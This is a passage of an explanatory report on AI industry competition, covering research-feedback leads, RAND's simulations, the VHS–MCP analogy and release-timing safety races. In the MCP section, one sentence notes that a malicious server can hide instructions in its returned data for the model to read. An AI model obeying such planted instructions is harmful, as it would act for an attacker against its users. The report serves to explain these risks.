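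The 15% threshold also determines whether a lead grows or shrinks, although the paper doesn't apply it to leads. In the model, new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. If two companies have the same staff and chips and neither can learn from the other, the lead widens above 15% and shrinks below it. It shrinks because the leader is working on harder problems and its better AI doesn't fully make up for that. If followers can also copy, the leader needs still more feedback to widen its lead. If f in the simple rule accounts for the rising difficulty, the 9% estimate implies that f is negative for now.

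Real companies differ in staff and chips, so a leader can stay ahead for other reasons. A better model can also bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback in their theory but have not yet estimated it.

Several things could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review of that code as the new bottleneck. If writing code takes half of a project's time, doing it eight times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster.

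Computing power for experiments is another bottleneck. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. AI can suggest more experiments, but each one still needs chips. Better methods may also need bigger training runs before they show a benefit, so a company that improved its methods without adding chips could stall.

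AI may also get better only at research that is quick to test. It can try thousands of ways to make a program run faster, but new ways for models to learn are harder to test. A leader could therefore pull ahead on the first kind of work without its products improving much for customers. Even that advantage is limited once most of the easy gains have been made, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

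Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at the harder work too. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in research with those of its own researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models Anthropic released in 2025. Better choices reduce the number of experiments needed, so this improvement could ease the shortage of computing power as well as of people.

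Forecasters disagree about how soon AI might greatly speed up AI research. In 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) whether the computing power available to AI, counting better methods as extra power, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two forecasts cover different events, because a system could build its successor without doing it any faster than people can.

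### RAND's three routes to a permanent lead

A lead could also grow without research feedback. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a February report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated an economic contest between two blocs, such as groups of countries. The leading bloc starts with better AI, wider use of it and more computing hardware. Sytsma calls it a "decisive economic advantage" when such gaps reinforce themselves and the follower can't close them in time to matter.

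Each gap tends to shrink as the follower learns, adopts AI and builds hardware, but it might grow in three ways. In an intelligence explosion, better AI directly speeds up the work on the next AI. In a development flywheel, people use the better AI more, and the company learns from that use how to improve it. In a hardware moat, AI raises the leading bloc's income, which pays for more data centres, so the bloc can use AI more and learn more.

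A lead can grow without self-improving AI if better technology attracts more use and more use improves the technology. Suppose the leader's advantages in technology and in use would each shrink by 20% a year on their own. They grow instead if the yearly effect of the use gap on the technology gap, multiplied by the yearly effect of the technology gap on the use gap, exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Effects of 0.25 each would be enough, but effects of 0.1 each would not.

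Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of values, chosen at random from wide ranges because there is little evidence for many of them. The leader's head start was three, six, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. He then counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two blocs started with equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open that gap.

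| Route | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion present | 1,942 |
| Hardware moat | 80 |
| Development flywheel | 2 |
| Total | 2,024 of 4,000 |

The gap appeared in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62% with a 24-month head start and fast investment. About a fifth of runs converged whatever the head start, so a longer one mostly widened gaps that would have grown anyway. Pure flywheels were rare, partly because growing use soon ran into a hardware shortage. In a summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

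The share of runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 51%, depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of permanent dominance. Each run drew the strength of research feedback, net of what followers learn, from a uniform range of −0.30 to 0.50. About 62% of runs, or roughly 2,500, therefore began with feedback stronger than spillovers, and almost four in five of those reached the gap. Only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so did. If there were only a 10% chance that feedback would exceed spillovers, about 13% of runs would be expected to reach the gap.

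Sytsma got 0.50 by assuming that only the leader automates its AI research, that this makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the advantage remains after rivals imitate the leader. The first assumption is the least convincing for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both report automating research, and followers a few months behind could soon do the same.

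It also matters that the model has only two blocs, with no alliances and no third parties that could sell technology to the follower. Among companies, a follower can learn from whichever leader is least careful, as Chinese developers reportedly did when they switched from Claude to GPT-6 Astra. A bloc could have a permanent lead even if no company inside it did. The model assumes that AI can completely replace human labour and stays under control, and it compares incomes but not military power.

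The hardware moat also works differently for companies. Anthropic led Microsoft, Google and Meta on the ECI in September 2026, though all three have spent far more on data centres. It rents much of its computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so some of its income pays for its rivals' hardware. An AI company with both the best model and its own data centres would be much closer to Sytsma's leader.

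The leading companies don't yet seem to be pulling apart. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the top model in March 2026 was 22 points ahead of the fourth company's on a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers, enough to win about 53% of the time. But the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%. Feedback could explain both findings if it helps the richest companies keep up with one another but helps the others less.

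Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong effort to restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Acting earlier worked better, so a follower that waits until it is sure whether the contest involves an intelligence explosion may act too late.

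### Keeping the strongest model private

A leader can affect both spillovers and feedback by deciding who gets to use its best model. When it sells access, rivals can distil the model, test it for clues about which ideas work, and use it in their own research, which gives them some of the same feedback. Microsoft engineers, for example, have used Claude to write code.

Suppose f is 0.4 and s is 0.6, with a third of the spillover coming from use of the leader's model and the rest from published research and departing staff. If the leader stopped selling its best model, s would fall to 0.4, and the gap, which shrinks by a fifth every year in the table, would stay the same size. To widen the gap, the leader would also need to publish less or keep more of its staff.

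Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview only with selected partners because of the model's hacking ability, but Anthropic's own researchers could use it. METR found that it could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. The restriction also kept rivals from using a strong research assistant.

If Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a large research advantage, it wasn't visible by June, when Claude Fable 5 took the ECI record by only about a point. Two months is probably too short for faster research to reach a finished product, so later models will be a better test.

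OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra less, putting it on sale in September 2026 but limiting its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported. Customers could still collect its answers on everything else, which is how DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly distilled it. Restricting only the dangerous abilities can keep them from attackers while doing little to protect the developer's lead.

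Even under a full restriction, followers can still learn a lot. An announcement shows rivals that something is possible, as OpenAI's o1 did for reasoning models, and partners and former employees know more than was announced. A follower can also make the same discovery independently, which becomes easier if AI makes research cheaper. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario of Anthropic's in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. A small follower with enough computing power might then need far fewer of the experienced researchers it now has to hire away from the leaders.

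Holding back a model also weakens the economic feedback that could help a leader stay ahead. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from new models. If it kept each one private for six months, customers could buy only older ones, and many could switch to a rival already selling a model as good as the unreleased one.

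## An open standard from a challenger, in video recorders and in AI agents

Two companies that were behind shared a technical standard with their rivals. The Victor Company of Japan (JVC) launched its VHS video recorder in October 1976, 17 months after Sony's Betamax, and licensed the design widely. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to other software, in November 2024. At the time, OpenAI had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and many times Anthropic's revenue. VHS later displaced Betamax, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted MCP.

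VHS and MCP are both interoperability standards, which let different companies' products work together. Unlike safety standards, they don't set rules for testing or releasing a product.

### Why a market settles on one standard

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three ways a product becomes more useful as more people own it. A telephone owner has more people to call, a computer owner gets more software, and a car owner finds more mechanics who know the model. The benefit extends across brands if the products are compatible. For example, any stereo could play any stereo record, so buyers didn't need to care how many others owned the same brand.

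Buyers often have to guess which network will be largest, and acting on that guess can make it true. Suppose two companies sell equally good products that cost nothing to make. Each can charge 7, plus four times the square root of the number of users that buyers expect in its network, minus the total number of units the two companies sell. Katz and Shapiro's equations then give the results below. In every row, each company sells the most profitable amount given its rival's sales, and the buyers' guess is correct.

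| | A's sales | B's sales | A's profit | B's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, buyers expect A to be larger | 9 | 1 | 81 | 1 | 50 |
| Incompatible, buyers expect equal sizes | 5.4 | 5.4 | 30 | 30 | 59 |
| Incompatible, buyers expect B to be larger | 1 | 9 | 1 | 81 | 50 |
| Compatible | 7.5 | 7.5 | 56 | 56 | 112 |

If the products are incompatible, either company can become dominant, depending only on what buyers expect. A later entrant can therefore win by convincing buyers, or the shops and manufacturers that serve them, that its network will be larger.

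In the table, if A is dominant, A loses 25 and B gains 55 from compatibility, so only B would want a shared standard. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while small companies tend to favour it even in some cases where it costs more than it is worth. In this example, the two companies together gain 30 from compatibility and buyers gain 62, so the companies would refuse to pay for some standards that are worth having.

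Luck can also determine the winner. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody prefers the left or right side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone drives on it. In his formal model, customers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but each adoption makes a technology more valuable to later customers.

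Suppose each customer values their preferred technology 3 points more than the other, and each existing user of a technology adds half a point to its value. Once one technology is seven users ahead, even people who would prefer the other choose it, and its lead only grows. If the two start level, one of them reaches that lead after 49 customers on average. If A already has four users when B goes on sale, A wins 79% of the time. B wins the other 21% without a better product or a clever strategy. Arthur concluded that the winning technology isn't necessarily the efficient one, and that small incentives can't always reverse the outcome. Six years later, Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, also found that lock-in can happen more easily when customers consider what later customers will choose.

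In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) found that a market can stay too long with an old standard because the first users to switch to a new one suffer most from temporary incompatibility. A market can also switch too soon, because users who switch don't consider the harm to those they leave behind. An established company can also use a temporary price cut to keep a newcomer out permanently.

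Arthur deliberately assumed that nobody owned the technologies or set their prices. An owner that expects to profit later can sell cheaply to early customers, sign up partners or share the design. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued that ownership and contracts can solve many of the problems this literature describes, and that economists had misapplied the idea of network externalities. Video recorders are a good case for comparing these views because both formats had owners.

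### How VHS overtook Betamax

*Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces the contest between Betamax and VHS through the companies' decisions. Both formats descended from the U-Matic, a bulky Sony machine for schools and other institutions, so they were similar in cost and performance. JVC needed about two years to reach the stage Sony had reached by late 1974.

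Sony knew it couldn't establish a world standard alone, but it was a difficult partner. It had started preparing its factory before it asked JVC and JVC's parent company, Matsushita, to adopt its design, so changing the design would have been expensive. In July 1975 it refused Hitachi a licence, partly because it still hoped Matsushita would adopt the design. It also refused to make recorders for other companies to sell under their own names.

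JVC had little manufacturing capacity, so it needed partners. By the end of 1976 it had lined up Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and Matsushita. It supplied finished machines to those that couldn't yet make them, and let partners help improve the design. It then did the same in Europe. The Japanese industry ministry favoured Sony, which already had a product on sale, but couldn't get the companies to agree.

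The clearest weakness of the first Betamax was that it could record for only an hour. The American television maker RCA had tested 200 recorders of its own with customers and concluded that a successful machine needed to record for at least two hours. VHS launched with two hours, and Sony matched it five months later. In February 1977 RCA asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and reached four hours in two months, although JVC's staff objected that the longer recordings spoiled the picture. Sony did not pass four hours until March 1979.

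RCA chose VHS, and General Electric, Magnavox and other American brands soon followed because they thought RCA's format would probably become dominant. Katz and Shapiro's model describes this kind of self-fulfilling expectation, though here the brands' expectations mattered before the buyers' did. Matsushita had also built enough capacity to supply the brands. In 1978 it could make 100,000 recorders a month, while Sony, Toshiba and Sanyo together could make 65,000 Betamax machines.

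| Year | Beta recorders made | VHS recorders made | VHS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 39% |
| 1977 | 424,000 | 339,000 | 44% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 60% |
| 1980 | 1.5 million | 2.9 million | 66% |
| 1984 | 6.0 million | 23.5 million | 80% |
| 1988 | 148,000 | 44.8 million | 99.7% |

Beta production rose every year until 1984. Sony's own output that year was about 2.7 million recorders, seven times as many as in 1977, so Sony could not easily tell from its sales alone that it was losing.

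VHS was already ahead by 1978, before the film rental boom that people often say decided the contest. Three-quarters of American video recorder owners had never bought a recorded tape at that point. Rental and sales of recorded tapes took off only in the 1980s, doubling every year from 1982 to 1986. Shops then stocked more films on VHS because more customers had VHS machines, which gave new customers another reason to buy one. In 1984 Zenith, the leading American television brand, left the Beta group. Cusumano and colleagues concluded that VHS would probably have won without film rental, but that rental sped up its win and ended any chance of Beta surviving as a second format.

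They attributed the early VHS lead to the companies' decisions, not to luck. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated how the American market might have developed under other conditions and found no point at which the VHS lead became irreversible. Sony's countermoves interrupted the rise of VHS only briefly. Both studies suggest that network effects enlarged an advantage that JVC and Matsushita had created and then had to keep defending. Arthur's model would fit better if neither format had had an owner.

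### How the Model Context Protocol works

A language model can only produce output such as text, so somebody has to connect it to other software before it can search a company's files or update a customer record. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, developers had to build a custom connection for every new source of data.

MCP replaces these with one format for messages between a client and a server. The client is the part of an AI application, such as the Claude desktop app, that connects to the server. The server is a program that gives access to one service, such as Slack or a database. It offers tools, which are actions such as searching messages or adding a row. A server can also offer documents and ready-made prompts (Willison, 2024).

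A user's question might lead to these steps:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has, and the server replies with a list of their names and descriptions.
2. The application gives the model this list together with the user's question.
3. The model decides that it needs the search tool and writes a request for it, with "otters" as the search term.
4. The client sends the request to the server, with the version of the protocol and the name of the application.
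5. The server runs the search and returns the results.
6. The application adds the results to the text in front of the model, which answers the user or asks for another tool.

The model never contacts the server itself, so the application can refuse a request or ask the user first.

In the version of the protocol that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July, each request carries everything the server needs to answer it. Earlier versions began with a setup exchange and could tie a client to one session. A company that runs 50 copies of its server can now let any copy answer any request, which makes it much easier to serve many users. If a tool needs the user's approval partway through, the server replies with a question, and the client resends the original request with the answer attached. The database company Supabase wants to use this to have users confirm the cost of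 a new project before its tool creates one.

Without a shared standard, connecting five models to 20 tools takes 5 × 20 = 100 separate connectors. With one, each model needs a client and each tool needs a server, which makes 5 + 20 = 25 pieces of software. The developer of a sixth model then has to write one client instead of 20 connectors, and the developer of a 21st tool has to write one server instead of five connectors. With two models and two tools there is no saving, since both methods need four pieces of software.

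This arithmetic treats every connector as equal work and leaves out the work that MCP does not remove. A business must still decide which records each model may read, check that the model uses the tools properly and keep its servers running. The repeated programming that MCP removes may be a small part of the cost for a bank and most of it for a start-up.

### How a competitor's protocol became the common one

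OpenAI had already tried something similar in March 2023, when it introduced plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services, but it closed them about a year later. Anthropic launched MCP with ready-made servers for popular software, including Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, and several makers of programming tools were working with the protocol from the start. This dealt with the usual problem of a new network, that clients and servers each have little reason to join before the other.

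OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, followed by Google in April and Microsoft, across many of its products, in May. Katz and Shapiro's theory suggests that the market leader would resist, but OpenAI had no large stock of connectors to protect after closing its plugins. MCP was also free and let OpenAI use servers that other people had already written. ChatGPT's main advantages with consumers, habit and a familiar name, didn't depend on keeping other companies' software incompatible.

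Rivals might still have hesitated to build on a standard that Anthropic controlled. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (2025), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for files that tell programming agents how to work on a project, and the payments company Block contributed an open-source agent called goose. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists eight founding members in the top tier, which costs $350,000, including the three contributors, Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft. The foundation later announced 97 more members.

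In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the software for building MCP clients and servers at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. The MCP project's own figure was close to 500 million. Neither figure is a count of users, because automated software builds can download the same package many times a day. Companies' actions are better evidence of adoption. Microsoft said MCP had helped its Foundry service grow from dozens of connections to thousands, and Amazon contributed an extension for long-running jobs.

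### Where standards still compete

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools. In April 2025 Google published Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents to pass work to one another, and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. A travel-booking agent could use Agent2Agent to ask an airline's agent for a booking, and the airline's agent could use MCP to look up seats. Google presented the two protocols as complementary. They may come to overlap, since one agent can treat another as a tool, and the MCP project listed communication between agents among its aims for 2026.

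Companies proposed several standards for payments by AI agents within a few months. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets a shopper complete a purchase inside a chat. The same month, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which gives shops and banks signed proof that a customer authorised an agent to buy something. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase had already introduced x402, which lets a program pay a website directly for access to data or a service. These protocols only partly overlap, and a shop could support more than one. But agreement is harder than it was for tools, because a payment standard affects who pays the fees, who bears the loss from fraud and which company keeps the customer's details.

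Instructions for programming agents are another case. Anthropic's Claude Code launched with its own file, CLAUDE.md, which serves much the same purpose as AGENTS.md. A developer can keep both with little effort, so neither side has much reason to adopt the other's file.

Anthropic has also begun to take the same approach with agents that operate physical devices. It opened a research preview of a shared specification for them, called a Model Hardware Standard, to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers.

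### What MCP changes for leaders and followers

A shared protocol lowers switching costs. A business that has connected 20 internal systems to Claude through MCP can reuse the same servers with a rival's model instead of building 20 new connectors, as it might have had to before. It will still have to test the new model, adjust its instructions and give it permission to use each system. No study has separated MCP's effect on switching from the effects of this remaining work or of falling prices.

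An open standard also makes it easier for new companies to enter the market. Claude's directory alone listed over 950 MCP servers in July 2026, and their owners can usually make them available to other applications. A new model developer that supports MCP therefore starts with tools that would have taken years to connect one by one. This is an indirect network effect, as when a computer becomes more useful because more software runs on it, but it doesn't favour the largest company because the network is shared. Followers benefit most, since they had the fewest connectors before. MCP doesn't reduce the cost of training a frontier model, which keeps out far more companies than a lack of connectors does.

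A company that creates a standard might also keep some influence over it. David Soria Parra, the Anthropic employee who co-invented MCP, still helps manage its releases. But the largest change in the July 2026 version, the removal of sessions, suited companies that run servers on a large scale, including Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic also got no obvious head start on the new version. Five days before the official release, Microsoft's GitHub (2026) announced that its server supported it, while Anthropic was still adding support to Claude's products on release day. Anthropic's influence seems to consist mainly of a strong voice in technical discussions.

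A security fault in a shared protocol can also affect every product that follows it, whereas a mistake in a separately written connector would affect only that connector. For example, an application may use several login services, and a malicious one can trick it into handing over a code that a legitimate service issued, which the attacker can then try to use. The July version of MCP closed such a hole by requiring the application to check which service a reply came from. The official software packages can include the repair, but it protects users only after developers update. The project has also promised to keep outdated features working for at least a year, which helps businesses plan but keeps weaker methods in use for longer.

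Other risks arise because it is easy to connect to a stranger's server. The model reads whatever the server returns, so a malicious server can hide instructions there. Server owners can label their tools as read-only or destructive, but a dishonest owner can label them falsely.

### Why JVC could earn from its standard and Anthropic could not

JVC earned money directly from VHS by selling recorders, though only a modest amount. In 1984 it made about 5 million machines, which was 17% of world production and almost twice Sony's output. It also controlled the design, and other manufacturers needed its agreement to use it. Even so, a teaching case from NYU Stern concludes that JVC did not earn much on its investment because it shared the technology openly. Matsushita, which had larger factories and a larger sales network, made 25% of the world's recorders in 1984. This fits Teece's theory well.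 JVC had to share its invention to win the contest, and much of the profit then went to the company that could make and sell the most machines.

MCP is a published description of how programs exchange messages, and developers can use it without buying anything, so Anthropic has no equivalent of JVC's recorder to sell. Charging for MCP would probably have failed, because OpenAI or Google could have written an alternative in months, as Google did for communication between agents. A competitor to JVC needed years of experience with precise recording heads and a factory to make them.

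Customers also had to commit more firmly to a video format than to an agent protocol. Few households would buy two recorders, and a Beta tape didn't fit a VHS machine. A software company can add a second protocol to its server with some extra programming. That makes a wrong choice cheaper and limits how much the owner of the winning protocol could charge.

Anthropic's return from MCP has to come from sales of Claude, where it is hard to measure. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, but OpenAI had adopted MCP by the end of March, and after that the protocol gave Claude few connections that ChatGPT couldn't also have. MCP might still have helped Anthropic by increasing the total work that businesses give to agents. Each use of a tool gives the model more text to process, and Anthropic's business customers pay by usage. Anthropic therefore had a better reason than most to make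 tools easy to connect, even if its rivals' models could use them too.

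## Releasing early or waiting, and what safety rules change

MCP helps rival models use the same tools, but it doesn't help a company decide when a model is safe enough to sell. Each company makes that decision alone, while watching its rivals. Another three months of testing might reveal a dangerous fault, but it would also give a competitor three months to sign up customers.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies choosing whether to release early or wait. Under some conditions competition makes both release too early, and under others both wait too long.

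### The gain from going first

In the model, each company has built an AI system and doesn't know whether it is safe. It can release the system now, or test it for one period and then decide. A safe system earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe one causes an accident as soon as it goes on sale, and its owner then withdraws it. The result depends on these quantities:

- λ is the probability that a company's system is unsafe.
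- L is what an accident costs the company, measured in periods of profit.
- δ is the weight of the second period compared with the first.
- k is the market share a company keeps if it releases first and its rival joins a period later. It is more than one half, which is the first-mover advantage.
- ρ is the correlation between the two systems' risks, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe).
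- β is the probability that testing finds the fault in an unsafe system.

The probability that both systems are safe, μSS, is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ). If both companies release at the same time, they split the market equally, and each bears half the cost of an accident with its own system.

Suppose testing is perfect (β = 1) and the rival waits. A company that releases now earns (1 − λ) − λL on average in the first period, when it would otherwise have earned nothing. In the second period, having gone first matters only if both systems are safe. If its own system is unsafe, it sells nothing either way. If only the rival's is unsafe, testing keeps the rival out and the company has the whole market either way. If both are safe, it gets a share of k instead of one half. The total gain from going first is therefore:

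(1 − λ) − λL + δ·μSS·(k − ½)

If λ = 0.2, L = 4.5, δ = 2, ρ = 0.5 and k = 0.7, then μSS = 0.72. The company expects to lose 0.1 in the first period (0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1), but its larger share later is worth 2 × 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.288, so going first gains it 0.188. If the rival also releases now, the two share the first-period market, so the expected loss halves and the gain is 0.238. The table shows what a company expects to earn over both periods.

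| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Wait | 0.59 | 0.88 |

Each company does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release and earn 0.83 each. If both had waited, they would have earned 0.88 each. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Even a perfect test can't prevent it, because neither company waits to use the test.

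The outcome depends heavily on k, the share of the market that the first mover keeps. With the other numbers unchanged, both companies release early if k is above about 57%, and both wait if it is below about 53%. In between, each company does whatever it expects the other to do, so both may release early only because each fears the other will. Business customers who can change models in a few weeks keep k close to one half, while habit, which seems to keep many ChatGPT users from switching, raises it. The pressure to release early should therefore be stronger for consumer products.

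Similarity between companies' systems also adds to the pressure. If ρ rises from 0 to 1, the value of the larger share rises from 0.256 to 0.32, because a company with a safe system is more likely to face a rival with a safe one. AI companies may be making their risks more alike by training on one another's outputs or building on the same open-weight model. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models because cheap alternatives weaken the first mover's hold on customers, but that support could also lead more companies to build on the same few models.

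Another remedy is to make companies pay more for accidents. For a company without rivals, the right liability is D / (1 + C), where D is the harm to society and C is what customers gain from a safe system. If D is 9 and C is 1, this gives the 4.5 used above, but at that level two rival companies still release too early. The liability L would have to exceed about 6.9 before waiting was better whatever the rival did. Higher liability works only if the company can pay, and a start-up could not pay for a catastrophe.

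### When each company waits for the other

A company can also learn from a rival's release without releasing its own system. If the two systems are alike and testing is unreliable, it can learn more from the first months the rival's system is on sale than from its own tests.

Suppose λ is still 0.2 and δ is still 2, but the risks are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). Testing now finds only 80% of faults, an accident costs 8, and the first mover keeps 55% of the market. A company that waits while its rival releases takes no risk, because it enters only if the rival's system proves safe. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 × 0.45 = 0.72.

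| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Wait | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Both companies wait, and each expects a payoff of 0.22, compared with 0.40 if both had released. By waiting they postpone sales and learn less about the systems, since their tests miss one fault in five. If the first mover kept 70% of the market instead, one company would release and the other would watch. Together they would earn as much as if both had released, because they would learn everything about both systems from one release.

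Choi and colleagues focus on the case in which an accident costs a company exactly one period's profit. Companies then race if a system is only slightly more likely to be unsafe than safe, and wait too long if the probability that it is unsafe is higher. Above about 73%, neither company would release early even if they could coordinate. A stronger first-mover advantage can turn excessive waiting into a race, but only if the probability is below two thirds.

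"Too long" means longer than would maximize the companies' combined profits. Customers also lose from the delay, but the public may prefer it if an accident would hurt many people. In the example, early release is better for society unless the harm from an accident is more than about 14 times the value of a safe system, per period, to the company and its customers together.

Frontier developers seldom seem to wait for one another to go first. A new model has usually set a record every few weeks, which fits the first table better than the second. This may be because accidents have not cost the companies much so far. A single expensive accident could change that, especially for developers whose models resemble the one that failed.

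The model also assumes that a company can undo a release, which is true of an AI model that runs on the company's own servers but not of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Testing in the model only reveals faults, whereas real developers use the time to fix them, so the model understates the value of waiting. It also leaves out any harm that one company's accident does to the other.

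### Does falling behind make people skip safety?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited players online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. A player who chose it against a Safe opponent got 2.4 points, and the opponent got 0.6.

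Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round, so players couldn't know when it would finish. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. A winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

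The main analysis covers 338 players and 2,888 choices. The last two columns of the table show what each player could expect from a nine-round race, the average length, if both players always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points if both always Safe | Points if both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk, measured before the race by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose players chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others.

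The prize helps explain why higher risk made so little difference. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would win the whole 100-point prize. Even in the 90% group, this carried only a 10% risk of losing everything. The player could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. Taking a small risk was therefore a good bet in every group, as long as the opponent didn't respond.

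A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This was the strongest pattern in the data, but Fernández Domingos and Han had not predicted it and found it by exploring the results.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The players also risked only their own small winnings, whereas an AI company can put other people at risk.

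In *Humans Are More Diverse*, language models played the same game and followed more extreme policies than people did, so the models are a poor substitute for human players in this kind of research.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on important benchmarks, according to *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026). OpenAI moved staff and money from planned products to its response. This shows that losing the lead made OpenAI hurry, but not that it cut back on safety work.

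### Why companies might want common rules

If companies mainly copy the risks their rivals take, a rule that stops any of them from starting to take those risks could leave all of them better off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes this case with a model in which each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe.

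An invented example shows the incentive to hurry. Two companies compete for a prize of 100, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, whichever one caused it. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of the prize and the risk of catastrophe is 5%, so each expects 45. If only one hurries, its chance of winning rises to 80% and the risk to 12%, so it expects 68 and the careful company expects 8. If both hurry, each again has a 50% chance of winning, but the risk is 20%, so each expects 30. Each company does better by hurrying whatever the other does, but a rule that made both careful would raise what each expects from 30 to 45.

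Companies may keep racing even when they expect a net loss. Suppose the risk of catastrophe when both hurry is 60%, so each expects to lose 10. A company that quit would have no chance of the prize and would still suffer if its rival caused a catastrophe. Staying in the race is better if the rival alone would create a risk above 10%. In the paper, companies keep racing at an expected loss once their number passes a critical size. Dziuda gives the same reason, "Because other firms are racing," in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

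This could explain why some AI executives continue to spend billions on their technology while warning about it and asking for regulation. They may want rules to relieve the pressure on them, whether or not they also want to protect the public. Government rules also avoid some of the antitrust trouble that competitors risk if they agree among themselves to slow down.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a single company can slow the race by credibly committing to caution, since its rivals then have less reason to hurry. Anthropic's experience counts against relying on this. It had promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but dropped the promise in February 2026. Qi quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going. Rivals had little reason to slow down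 for a promise that Anthropic could withdraw when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage.

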